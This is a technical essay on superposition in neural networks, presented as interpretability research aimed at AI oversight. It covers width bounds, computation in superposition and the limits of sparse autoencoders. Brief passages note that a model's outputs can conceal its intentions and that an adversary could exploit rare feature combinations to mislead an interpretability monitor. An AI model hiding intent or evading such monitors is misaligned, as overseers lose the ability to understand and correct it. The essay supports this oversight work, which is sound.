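# Training neural networks to have less superposition, and what it costs

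## Features, neurons and what "less superposed" can mean

Superposition means that a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French" or "this photograph contains a dog". Because features share dimensions, a single unit of the network often responds to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed this effect in small networks trained on synthetic data and suggested that large networks work the same way. If they do, superposition is a serious obstacle to mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a network's behaviour by its internal computations. That is a reason to ask whether training could produce less of it.

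Overseers of AI systems want readable internals because behavioural tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one. These tests can also miss an intention that the model's outputs conceal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds another reason, the need for safety guarantees that also hold for untested inputs.

### Inside a transformer

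Most current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every possible next token. Training lowers the next-token loss,

−(1/T) Σ log P(xₜ | earlier tokens),

which is the average, over the T tokens of a text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes general language understanding as a by-product of this one objective. Nothing in the formula rewards internals that a person can read.

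At each position in the text, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. It starts as a vector that represents the token, and each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. Attention heads add information from earlier positions, while feedforward layers work on each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into next-token probabilities.

The neurons are in the feedforward layer, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write as g(xW_in)W_out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The matrix W_in turns the residual-stream vector x into a longer list of numbers, and the activation function g acts on each number separately to give the neuron activations. A common choice for g is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each neuron adds its row of W_out to the residual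 stream in proportion to its activation, so a neuron amounts to a pattern detector paired with a vector that the layer adds when the pattern appears.

### Activations as sums of features

Most work on superposition assumes that an activation vector h, with m dimensions, is a weighted sum:

h = Wf = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Here d is the number of features and fᵢ is the value of feature i on the current input, which is zero if the feature is absent. The vector wᵢ, a column of the matrix W, is that feature's direction. Usually only a small number k of features are active on one input. The model is an approximation, and Barez and colleagues list representations that do not fit it. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions of a feature without committing firmly to any.

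A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions. With more features than that, some directions must overlap, and overlap disturbs reading. Suppose that someone reads feature i by projecting h onto wᵢ. The result is

‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ fⱼ, summed over all j ≠ i.

The first term is the signal and the sum is interference from other active features.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a set of features to be in superposition. Every feature must have a direction that overlaps with another's, and a single decoder, a function from h back to the feature values, must recover every feature to within a chosen tolerance. The second condition rules out a layer that mixes its features so much that they can't be recovered. The paper measures recovery by R², which is one minus the ratio of the decoder's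 mean squared error to the feature's variance. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the feature's average.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example of superposition shows why a network would learn overlapping features. It comes from the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works it out exactly. Two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, share a layer with a single dimension. The first feature raises the activation and the second lowers it, so h = f₁ − f₂.

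A linear decoder can only multiply h by a constant and add another constant. Its best possible R² for either feature is the squared correlation between that feature and h. The variance of h is the sum of the equal variances of f₁ and f₂, so this squared correlation is exactly one half. Every linear decoder therefore leaves at least half the variance of each feature unexplained, however rare the features are.

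A ReLU decoder does much better. It takes ReLU(h) as its estimate of f₁ and ReLU(−h) as its estimate of f₂. If only the first feature is present, h is 1 and the decoder returns (1, 0). If only the second is present, h is −1 and it returns (0, 1). It is also right when both are absent. It fails only when both are present, because they cancel and h looks like an empty input. That happens with probability p², and dividing by the variance p(1 − p) gives

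R² = 1 − p/(1 − p).

This is 0.89 at p = 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.01. If the dimension instead represents only the first feature, and the second is treated as always absent, the total squared error is p. Sharing the dimension gives an error of 2p², which is smaller whenever p is below one half and fifty times smaller at p = 0.01.

Larger arrangements behave similarly. With three feature directions at 120° to one another in a plane, a ReLU decoder can read any non-negative feature exactly when it is the only one active. If all three are equally active, they sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this from none being active. Because a nonlinear decoder can succeed where a linear one fails, a poor score from a linear probe (a linear decoder that researchers fit to detect a named property) does not prove that the property is missing from the layer.

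### Polysemantic neurons are a different matter

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, although people often treat the two as the same thing. Suppose two features each have their own neuron, and we rotate both feature directions by 45°. The first feature now raises both neurons' activations, and the second raises one and lowers the other, so both neurons are polysemantic. But there is no superposition, because the directions are still perpendicular, neither feature interferes with the other, and rotating back restores the original arrangement.

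Superposition does imply polysemantic neurons. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, every feature must still affect at least one neuron's activation, so at least one neuron must respond to two or more features.

Some apparent polysemanticity also comes from the observer's choice of features. A network can multiply x by y using the identity xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²]/4, with some neurons responding to the sum and others to the difference. A researcher who varies x and y one at a time will find neurons that respond to both, even though the problem has only two dimensions and the network uses only two quantities.

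In a purely linear network, there is no reason to expect features to line up with neurons. One can rotate the hidden layer, undo the rotation in the next matrix, and get the same output, so no set of axes is better than another. An activation function that works on each number separately makes the neuron axes matter to the computation. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we first rotate (1, −1) by 45°, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The neuron axes in such a network are usually called a privileged basis.

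Privileged axes encourage features to align with neurons but don't guarantee it. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer of their toy model, many neurons each represented a single feature. As they made the features sparser, more neurons became polysemantic, and some trained models contained both kinds of neuron.

The residual stream has no activation function. Components read from it and write to it through matrices, so one can rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices to match, and have the same model. The architecture therefore gives no reason to expect individual coordinates to be meaningful. In trained models, however, some coordinates do stand out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that in a model with 200 million parameters, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates, out of 1,280, that reached extreme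 values. Rotating a version of the model whose normalization treated all directions alike barely changed its loss, so the computation did not depend on those coordinates. They tentatively attributed the extreme values to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales each weight's update separately. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* describes testing that explanation by rotating a network's parameters, training it, and then undoing the rotation. Plain gradient descent gives the same model as it would without the rotation, while Adam gives a different one.

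### Sparse autoencoders and ablation

In a toy model the feature directions are there to look at. In a trained language model nobody knows them, and researchers have to estimate them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that they train afterwards on the model's activations. Its encoder turns h into a long list of coefficients z, usually several times longer than h, and its decoder D rebuilds h as Dz. In the standard version, training minimises

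‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, the sum of the absolute coefficients times a constant λ, pushes most coefficients to zero. Each column of D is then a candidate feature direction. The procedure leaves the model unchanged, so it is an alternative to training a network with less superposition. It is also a way to check whether such training worked, but the results need careful interpretation, because Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

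Ablation tests what a component does. The researcher switches the component off by holding it at zero or at its average value, then measures how the output changes. If performance collapses, the component is necessary. Ablating everything else shows whether it is sufficient.

### Four quantities that training might change

A claim that a training method gives "less superposition" could be about any of four quantities. These can change independently, so the claim means little if the quantity is unspecified.

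The measure closest to the definition is the number of recoverable features per dimension, which Shi and colleagues call the packing degree. It is the size of the largest set of features that meets both conditions with one decoder, divided by m. A value above 1 means that the layer holds more readable features than dimensions. The value depends on which decoders are allowed. In the example of two rare features in one dimension, it is 2 if a ReLU decoder is allowed, and 0 if only linear decoders are allowed and the tolerance is below one half. A lower packing degree is not necessarily an improvement, because a network can achieve it by dropping the second feature, which removes all the interference but also loses whatever the feature was useful for. The true features of a trained language model are unknown, so any figure for such a model is an estimate.

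Overlap between directions is a matter of geometry alone. One measure is coherence, the largest absolute cosine between any two feature directions. Elhage and colleagues preferred a figure for each feature, the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length one and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature with its own dimension scores 1, each of two opposed features scores 1/2, and each of five features in a regular pentagon scores 2/5.

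Overlap between features can make them easier to recover. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. Words that tend to occur together received overlapping directions, so the presence of "December" helped the autoencoder correctly reconstruct "Christmas". This arrangement was most prominent when the layer was very narrow or when training penalised large weights. If the data vary along few enough directions, even a linear decoder can recover such features perfectly. A penalty on all overlap would discourage this helpful arrangement.

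The third quantity is the share of neurons with one clear description, which is what most people mean when they call a network readable. The 45° rotation lowers this share from all neurons to none, while the overlap stays at zero. The measure is sensible for feedforward layers but not for the residual stream, whose coordinates are not neurons in this sense. A person or another model must also write and judge the descriptions. Even a good description of when a neuron is active does not establish that the network uses that neuron for anything.

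A circuit is the part of the network that carries out one behaviour, such as closing a string in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, measured circuit size on 20 small Python tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that still reached a target loss, holding every deleted node at its average activation. They then counted the nonzero weights connecting the remaining nodes.

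By this measure, models they trained with most weights at zero had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same next-token loss. But when they checked the nodes of one of these circuits against the whole range of training text, only some were exactly monosemantic, and they call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". Circuit size also depends on the units being counted, so a circuit that is large in one set of units may be small in another, even though the network is the same. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the feedforward neurons of ordinary language models are as sparse a basis as the directions of sparse autoencoders.

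## How much width it takes to avoid overlap

When features outnumber dimensions, the smallest possible amount of overlap depends only on the number of features, d, and the number of dimensions, m. Most of the theory assumes the feature directions are known. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) calls that unrealistic for a trained network, but the assumption makes it possible to calculate how much width is needed to remove overlap.

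### The smallest possible overlap

Scale every feature direction to length one and write the cosines between all pairs in a square table with d rows and d columns. Each diagonal entry is the cosine of a direction with itself, which is 1, so the diagonal sums to d. The eigenvalues of the table have the same sum, and at most m of them are nonzero, because the directions have only m coordinates. The squares of all the entries add up to the same total as the squares of the eigenvalues, and that total is smallest when m eigenvalues all equal d/m. The squared entries therefore add up to at least d²/m. Taking away the d ones on the diagonal leaves at least d(d − m)/m for the d(d − 1) overlaps. The largest overlap can't be smaller than the root of their average square, so

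coherence ≥ √((d − m) / (m(d − 1))).

This is the Welch bound, which dates from 1974; Shi and colleagues give the same derivation.

In a layer with 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 features, the bound is 0.03, which corresponds to an angle of about 88.3° instead of 90°. Even overlaps this small can add up. If 20 features are active on each input, each with a random value of +1 or −1, projecting onto the direction of one active feature gives its value plus 19 unwanted contributions of about 0.03 each. Their signs are random, so they partly cancel, and the typical total is √19 × 0.03, or about 0.13. If all 19 had the same sign, the total would be 0.57, more than half of the signal.

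Arranging the feature directions carefully hardly reduces the typical noise. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions have a root-mean-square overlap of 0.032, which gives noise of 0.14, and the best possible arrangement lowers that noise by about 5 percent. So if the features are unrelated, a training method can't reduce the noise much by only moving the directions around. It has to represent fewer features or use more dimensions.

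To remove the overlap entirely, the network must either become ten times as wide, with 10,000 dimensions, or drop 9,000 of its features. Widening it less still lowers the bound, to 0.02 at 2,000 dimensions and 0.01 at 5,000, but the bound reaches zero only when every feature has its own dimension. In a dense network, making two layers ten times as wide gives a square matrix between them a hundred times as many weights.

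### How much width each decoder needs

Whether noise of 0.13 does harm depends on how the next layer, or a researcher, reads the features. Purely linear decoders get low R² scores. Shi and colleagues show that, for d uncorrelated features with equal variance in m dimensions, every linear decoder leaves a total squared error of at least (d − m) times the variance of one feature. A linear decoder therefore explains at most m/d of a feature's variance on average, which is one tenth here. The same formula gives the ceiling of one half for two features in one dimension.

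Most of this error comes from the roughly 9,980 features that are absent on any input, because the reading of each one picks up a little noise. A threshold removes nearly all of this noise. Suppose the reader treats every value between −½ and ½ as zero, the directions are random, and the noise is normally distributed. The reader then misses an active feature on about one input in 350, and reports about four absent features as present on each input.

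Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, calculates how much width makes such mistakes rare. With random directions and no other source of noise, a width of

(2k/ε²) ln(2d/δ)

is enough to read every feature to within ε, except with probability δ. For the running example, with an error below one half and a failure rate of 1 percent, this comes to about 2,300 dimensions. The number of features enters only through its logarithm. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, cite a count of about 12 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. For that many features, with 20 active, the formula gives about 3,500 dimensions, whereas avoiding overlap would take 12 million.

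Vompa's guarantee covers typical inputs, whose active features are independent of the feature directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, required a single linear map to read every feature to within ε on every input with at most k active features. One way to achieve this is to keep every overlap below ε/k, so that k active features can't add up to an error above ε. Random directions satisfy this condition at a width proportional to k² log d. With the constants in the proof, the running example needs about 59,000 dimensions, nearly six times as many as it would take to give each feature its own dimension. The guarantee is useful only with far more features. For 12 million features, it requires about 104,000 dimensions.

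Garg and colleagues also proved that the width must be at least of the order of (k²/log k) log(d/k), so no other choice of directions and linear map does much better. In a much narrower layer, every large enough group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. This creates so many interfering pairs that some feature has at least 2k others interfering with it, and at least k of those push its reading the same way. When exactly k of these are active and no other features are, the error in that reading exceeds ε.

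Adding a bias and a ReLU to the linear map doesn't change this result, because a ReLU never reverses the order of two readings. The ReLU decoder that reads two rare features from one dimension is consistent with this, because it fails on some inputs. Those failures are rare enough that they barely affect an average such as R², but they rule out a guarantee for every input.

The same paper shows that high coherence doesn't always make features hard to read. Errors arise when one feature's reading vector overlaps with another feature's direction, and those two vectors need not be related. Garg and colleagues added one large shared vector to all the feature directions and a different one to all the reading vectors. The feature directions became nearly parallel, yet a linear map could still read every feature if the width was increased by a constant factor. This construction needs long vectors.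 If all the vectors have length close to one, the feature directions must be nearly perpendicular for the readings to be accurate.

A decoder that does more computation on each input needs less width. Basis pursuit, a form of sparse optimisation, finds the set of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values that would produce the observed activation. Garg and colleagues compare their result with classical theorems by Candès, Romberg, Tao and Donoho, which show that basis pursuit exactly recovers every input with at most k active features at a width proportional to k log(d/k). In the running example, k ln(d/k) is 124, so 1,000 dimensions are enough if the constant of proportionality is at most about eight.

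| Way of reading | Inputs covered | Width, up to a constant | With k = 20 and d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate dimension for each feature | All | d | 10,000 |
| One linear map (Garg and colleagues) | Every input with k active features | k² log d | About 59,000 |
| One linear map (Vompa) | Typical inputs with k active features | k log d | About 2,300 |
| Sparse optimisation | Every input with k active features | k log(d/k) | 124 times a constant |

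An older guarantee for sparse optimisation uses only the coherence μ. Suppose that two different sets of feature values, each with at most k nonzero entries, gave the same activation. Their difference would be a combination of at most 2k directions that cancels to zero. But 2k directions can't cancel if (2k − 1)μ is below 1, because along the direction with the largest coefficient all the others together are too weak to offset it. The feature values are therefore unique whenever

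k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

Donoho and Elad proved in 2003 that basis pursuit finds them under the same condition. With a coherence of 0.03, the limit is 17 active features, just short of the 20 in the example. For random directions, the limit drops to 3, because the largest of the 50 million overlaps is about 0.18.

This guarantee is pessimistic because it assumes that every overlap is as large as the largest one and that they all add up in the same direction. By the Welch bound, coherence is at least about 1/√m when features far outnumber dimensions, so a guarantee based on coherence alone can cover at most about √m/2 active features. The classical theorems instead use the restricted isometry property, which requires every small group of directions to behave almost like perpendicular vectors. Random directions have this property even when a few pairs overlap substantially.

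A standard sparse autoencoder reads features with a linear map and a simple nonlinearity, so Vompa counts it among the linear decoders. Transformers can in principle decode iteratively over several layers, so a language model could use features that it packs too densely for a sparse autoencoder to read.

### Computing with shared neurons

A network must store features and also compute new ones. Theorists often study this computation with logical ANDs. Each input feature is 0 or 1, and each output feature must be 1 when two particular inputs are both 1, and 0 otherwise. One neuron can compute an AND as ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1). If each output has its own neuron, every neuron is monosemantic, and d′ outputs take d′ neurons.

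*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) showed how to do this with far fewer neurons. Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it activates when at least two inputs in its subset are on. To read the AND of a pair, they averaged the neurons connected to both inputs. Other inputs sometimes activate some of these neurons, but the average is approximately right if few inputs are on at once. One layer can compute the ANDs of all d(d − 1)/2 pairs, and the number of neurons grows only as a power of log d. If the inputs already overlap, the width is about √d times logarithmic factors.

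These results describe how width grows with the number of inputs, and are poor guides to actual sizes. Shi and colleagues point out that one of the formulas contains the eighth power of log d, which is about 25 billion for a million inputs. Deeper circuits also need more width, because errors build up from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues inserted layers to reduce these errors, and the width for deep circuits rises to about d^(2/3). They also proved that a wide enough layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of inputs readable, so a probe can find an AND that the network never uses.

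Adler and Shavit set a harder task. Their network must be able to compute any ordered list of d′ ANDs, and its weights determine which list it computes. Even with the pairs fixed, there are d′! possible orders, and each one is a different function. The weights need log₂(d′!) bits to distinguish them, or roughly d′ log d′. For a million outputs this is about 18.5 million bits. The order of magnitude stays the same if the network may err on a fixed fraction, below one half, of the test inputs.

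If the network consists of a fixed number of m × m matrices with a fixed number of bits per weight, the bit count implies that the width m must be at least on the order of √(d′ log d′). At 16 bits per weight, for example, 18.5 million bits fill one matrix with about 1,075 rows and columns.

Adler and Shavit also built a network that comes close to this limit, with about √d′ log d′ neurons. It assigns most ANDs a random set of neurons, called a channel, and different channels may partly overlap. Both inputs feed into the channel, and a bias of −1 lets a signal through only if both are on. Averaging over the channel reduces the noise from other channels, and a threshold removes the rest, so the next layer starts from a clean signal. The main proof assumes that at most two inputs are active. Allowing k active inputs multiplies the width by about k · 2ᵏ · log d, and at k = 20, k · 2ᵏ alone is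 about 21 million.

The √d result of Hänni and colleagues doesn't break this lower limit, even though √d is only about the fourth root of the number of pairs. Computing all pairs is one fixed task, so the weights that do it don't need to record which pairs matter. The weights of whatever reads the output hold that information.

The blog post *Circuits in Superposition 2* reaches a similar limit by embedding many small networks in a large one. Active small networks leak into inactive ones, and this leakage becomes noise in the next layer. Suppose the large network has m neurons per layer, each small network has c, and at most z small networks are active at a time. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the large network can hold about m²/(z²c²) small ones before the worst errors overwhelm the signal. With m = 10,000, z = 20 and c = 4, that is about 15,600 small networks, compared with 2,500 if each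 had its own neurons. With m = 1,000, it is about 156 compared with 250, so sharing neurons gains nothing. The number of features a layer can merely store, in contrast, grows exponentially with m.

### Weights, not neurons, as the scarce resource

Adler and Shavit conclude that a network's parameter count is a good estimate of how many features it computes. This suggests, though they don't prove it, that overlap lets a network use fewer neurons but not necessarily fewer nonzero weights.

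The bit count allows a shared network to compute a million ANDs with a width of about a thousand neurons, although the known construction needs at least 20 times that width because of its logarithmic factor. A dense thousand-by-thousand matrix has a million weights. Giving each AND its own neuron would take a width of a million, but only three million nonzero weights, since each neuron needs two incoming weights and one outgoing weight. So few weights are enough because their positions also carry information. Specifying which two of a million inputs a neuron connects to takes about 40 bits.

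If this reasoning holds, the main obstacles to avoiding overlap are the width required and the hardware. A million-by-million matrix has 10¹² entries, and a processor built for dense matrices multiplies by every one, even though only two in a million are nonzero in this example. Experiments are needed to determine how much of this wasted computation sparse training can avoid in practice.

The inference holds only if the inputs are separate too. Suppose the million neurons read from a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions in which features still overlap. Each neuron may then need 1,000 nonzero weights to pick out its two inputs, for a total of a billion. Splitting up the neurons of a feedforward layer is therefore not enough to make its weights sparse. ANDs of two inputs are also a favourable case, since a feature that depends on thousands of others needs thousands of weights in either design.

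Some experimental evidence supports treating weights as the limit. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites work by Kong and colleagues (2025) in which reducing interference at a fixed number of parameters improved performance.

### How far the bounds apply to language models

Adler and Shavit's lower bound applies to families of functions, but a trained language model is a single function, and any particular list of ANDs may have a short description. They suggest extending the argument by training one architecture on many shuffled versions of a text with r words. The architecture would need about r log r bits if sufficiently different shuffles always led to clearly different functions, but they have not proved this condition holds.

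The formulas also depend on how many features a language model has and how many are active at once, which nobody knows. Hänni and colleagues consider it open whether even a significant fraction of features are sparse. With 100 active features instead of 20, Vompa's formula gives about 11,600 dimensions for the running example, more than it would take to avoid overlap altogether. Small design choices can matter as much. When a layer computes ANDs in *The Ball and the Box* (2026), setting one bias to a midpoint value instead of the best value reduces the number of features the layer can tolerate to its fourth root, for example from a million to about 32.

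Real features are also related to one another, unlike random directions. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes incidental overlap, where unrelated features share dimensions to save space, from structural overlap, where the features' arrangement represents a relationship between them. For example, the days of the week may share a plane because their order is cyclic. Giving each day its own dimension would take more width and could lose that relationship, so a count of features overstates the width a readable network needs.

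For ordinary text, guarantees for typical inputs seem closer to what a model needs than guarantees for every input. But guarantees for every input are still useful for oversight. Vompa notes that a decoder helped by the overlap between "Christmas" and "December" may still have to handle "Christmas in July", and someone who wanted to mislead a monitor would look for unlucky combinations like this.

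It is also uncertain whether training finds these shared computations. Adler and Shavit report that later work found their channels in small networks trained by gradient descent. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a toy model for the pairwise AND task that does not approach the theoretical limits, because it has few neurons but many parameters.

Shi and colleagues review related experiments in which a network with 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. The network appeared to do better than one that computes 50 features perfectly and drops the rest. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found that this advantage came from an unintended mixing of features in the target and vanished when they removed the mixing. Without the mixing, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found that training with squared error made the network compute half of the features and drop the others.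 When they used the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, the network handled all 100. Each feature then used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 features.

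## What dictionary learning can recover, and what training could guarantee

Someone studying a trained model has to estimate both the feature directions (W) and the feature values (f) from many samples of h = Wf. If several different estimates fit the samples equally well, good reconstruction is only weak evidence that any one of them is correct.

Reordering the features, or doubling a feature's direction while halving its value, leaves every activation the same. Researchers therefore call features identifiable if every explanation that fits the data and the stated assumptions matches the true one up to reordering and scaling.

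### When features are identifiable

Suppose only features 1 and 2 are active on some inputs, and only features 1 and 3 on others. The activations from each group fill a plane, and the two planes meet in a line along the direction of feature 1. If features 1 and 2 always appeared together, many pairs of directions in their plane would explain the data equally well. Identifying features therefore requires them to appear in varied combinations as well as sparsely.

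Hillar and Sommer turned this idea into a general theorem in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011). The theorem assumes the spark condition, which means that two different sets of feature values, each with at most k nonzero entries, never give the same activation. It also assumes that the data include k + 1 random samples of every possible combination of k features. Then any d directions that rebuild each sample from at most k of them are the true ones, up to reordering and scaling, whatever algorithm found them. For 10,000 features with 20 active, this takes about 8 × 10⁶² samples. The theorem shows that this many samples are enough, but it doesn't show that they are all necessary.

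Stronger assumptions about the data reduce the number of samples needed. In *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) studied layers with d dimensions and d features, where each feature is active at random. They proved that a number of samples proportional to d log d is enough to determine the features. A mixture of two features is nonzero on more samples than either feature alone, so the true features are the sparsest signals that a linear reading of the activations can produce. Their algorithm finds these signals efficiently if no more than about √d features are active at once, or about 32 in a layer of 1,000 dimensions. Finding the features therefore relies on sparsity even when there is no superposition.

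*New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2013) gives a method for layers with more features than dimensions, based on comparing activations in pairs. When coherence is low, two activations with no feature in common are nearly perpendicular, so a large inner product indicates a shared feature. The algorithm links pairs with large inner products and looks for overlapping clusters, each made up of the activations that contain one particular feature. It estimates that feature's direction as the direction in which the cluster varies most. The proof also assumes that features do not co-occur much more often than they would by chance.

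With 10,000 features and 20 active at a time, their formula gives about 40 million samples, times an unspecified constant. But even when the features overlap as little as possible, the number of active features must stay below roughly √m/log m, where m is the number of dimensions. For a layer of 1,000 dimensions, that limit is about five, again times a constant, so 20 may be too many.

### Guarantees and failures for sparse autoencoders

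Sparse autoencoders are easier to run on large models than these algorithms, but theorists have only recently analysed what they recover. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) proved that sparse autoencoders can recover the true features under certain conditions, if we also allow dictionaries that split a feature into several finer ones. The conditions include few active features, low coherence and low co-occurrence. Among the inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contain any other given feature must be well below 1/√d, which is 1 percent for 10,000 features. Ordinary text can violate this last condition, since "December" surely appears in more than 1 percent of passages about Christmas.

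Their training method adjusts each neuron's bias until the neuron is active on a target share of inputs. They proved that a simplified version recovers every feature if the feature directions are random and the features are about equally common. In simulations with 256 features in 48 dimensions, recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√d. The proof requires about a million neurons per feature when each input has three equally strong features and each neuron is active on 1 percent of inputs. The simulations needed at most three neurons per feature, because once one neuron has learned a feature, others are less likely to learn it too. The proof doesn't account for this effect.

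*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the best possible weights instead of following the training. If the feature directions form opposed pairs or regular polygons, as they do in toy models, an autoencoder with the true directions is optimal, but the feature values it returns can still be wrong. In one example, three features have the values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first has its own dimension, and the other two point in opposite directions along a second one. The layer holds 0.5 and 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the autoencoder returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature looks weaker than the weakest and the third disappears. The paper concludes that full recovery requires extreme sparsity, in effect one active feature at a time.

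No other decoder could recover those values either, because the opposed features partly cancel. Changing how the network represents them could help.

A different failure comes from the autoencoder's objective. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows that an autoencoder with more neurons than there are features can reach almost zero reconstruction error without learning any true direction. This is consistent with the uniqueness theorem, which fixes the number of directions and allows at most k of them per sample. An ordinary ReLU autoencoder has neither restriction.

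Training can also stall at a poor solution. In a small example from the same paper, one neuron responds to two perpendicular features and outputs their midpoint, while a second neuron never activates. The gradient is zero, although giving each feature its own neuron would remove all the error. Feature hierarchies cause a related problem called absorption, in which a neuron for "dog" stops responding to Border Collies because another neuron responds specifically to them.

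These failures depend heavily on the type of autoencoder. Tang and colleagues tested several types on synthetic data with 1,000 features, about 10 active at a time, in 768 dimensions. A TopK autoencoder, which keeps only a fixed number of its largest coefficients on each input, recovered 85 percent of the features, and a standard ReLU autoencoder recovered none. Tying some of the TopK autoencoder's directions to known features raised its recovery of the remaining features to 88 percent.

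### Autoencoders with nearly random directions

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a more crowded synthetic layer, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 active. When some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71 percent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent.

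When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK, which sets the number of coefficients for a whole batch of inputs instead of for each input, recovered 3 out of 3,200. Yet in the test by Tang and colleagues, BatchTopK recovered 85 percent, even with a stricter criterion for a match. One likely reason for the difference is the width of the layer. The expression k ln(d/k), which sets the scale for sparse optimisation, is 101 for the layer with 100 dimensions and 46 for the layer with 768. The tests also differ in other ways, including the size of the autoencoders, so this comparison is only suggestive.

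Korznikov and colleagues then turned to two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, whose true features are unknown. They trained ordinary autoencoders alongside versions in which every direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The constrained versions scored almost as well on common evaluations:

| Evaluation | Fully trained | Held near random start |
|---|---|---|
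| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predicting activity from a written description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of detecting a named property from one coefficient | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at changing one fact while leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A direction held to a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting point, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, explained variance dropped to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6, so the constrained autoencoders may have learned something real. Still, the result shows that high scores on these evaluations are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's features. Korznikov and colleagues present it as a criticism of the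 evaluations, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

Agreement between separately trained autoencoders is a more demanding test. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) proved in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that, under suitable assumptions, an autoencoder too small to represent every feature recovers the most common ones, and larger autoencoders keep those and add rarer ones. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70 percent of the features in autoencoders with 4,096 directions had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. Between autoencoders trained on different kinds of data, 26 to 59 percent of features matched. For principal component analysis, a standard method that doesn't use sparsity, the match rate was mostly zero and never above 15 percent.

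Nearly random directions should score poorly on such a test. Even if two of them start out unrelated and move as far towards the same feature as the constraint allows, their cosine is only about 0.36. The agreement is therefore good evidence that the autoencoders respond to structure in the embeddings, but it doesn't establish that a model uses that structure.

### Recoverable overlap as a goal for training

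If recovery fails partly because of how the network arranges its features, training could aim to make overlap reversible instead of removing it. This weaker goal might require much less width, since the width needed for sparse optimisation depends mainly on how many features are active at once.

*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) comes closest to a theorem about this goal. It considers a classifier whose labels depend on the features only through a smaller number of weighted sums. If these sums satisfy the spark condition and the layer has at least one dimension for each, the best possible classifier satisfies the condition too. Its neurons may be polysemantic, but a sparse decoder can still recover every feature. In synthetic experiments, a decoder fitted with access to the true features was nearly perfect. Dictionary learning without that access reached an average correlation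 of about 0.86 with the true features when one was active at a time, and did worse when more were active.

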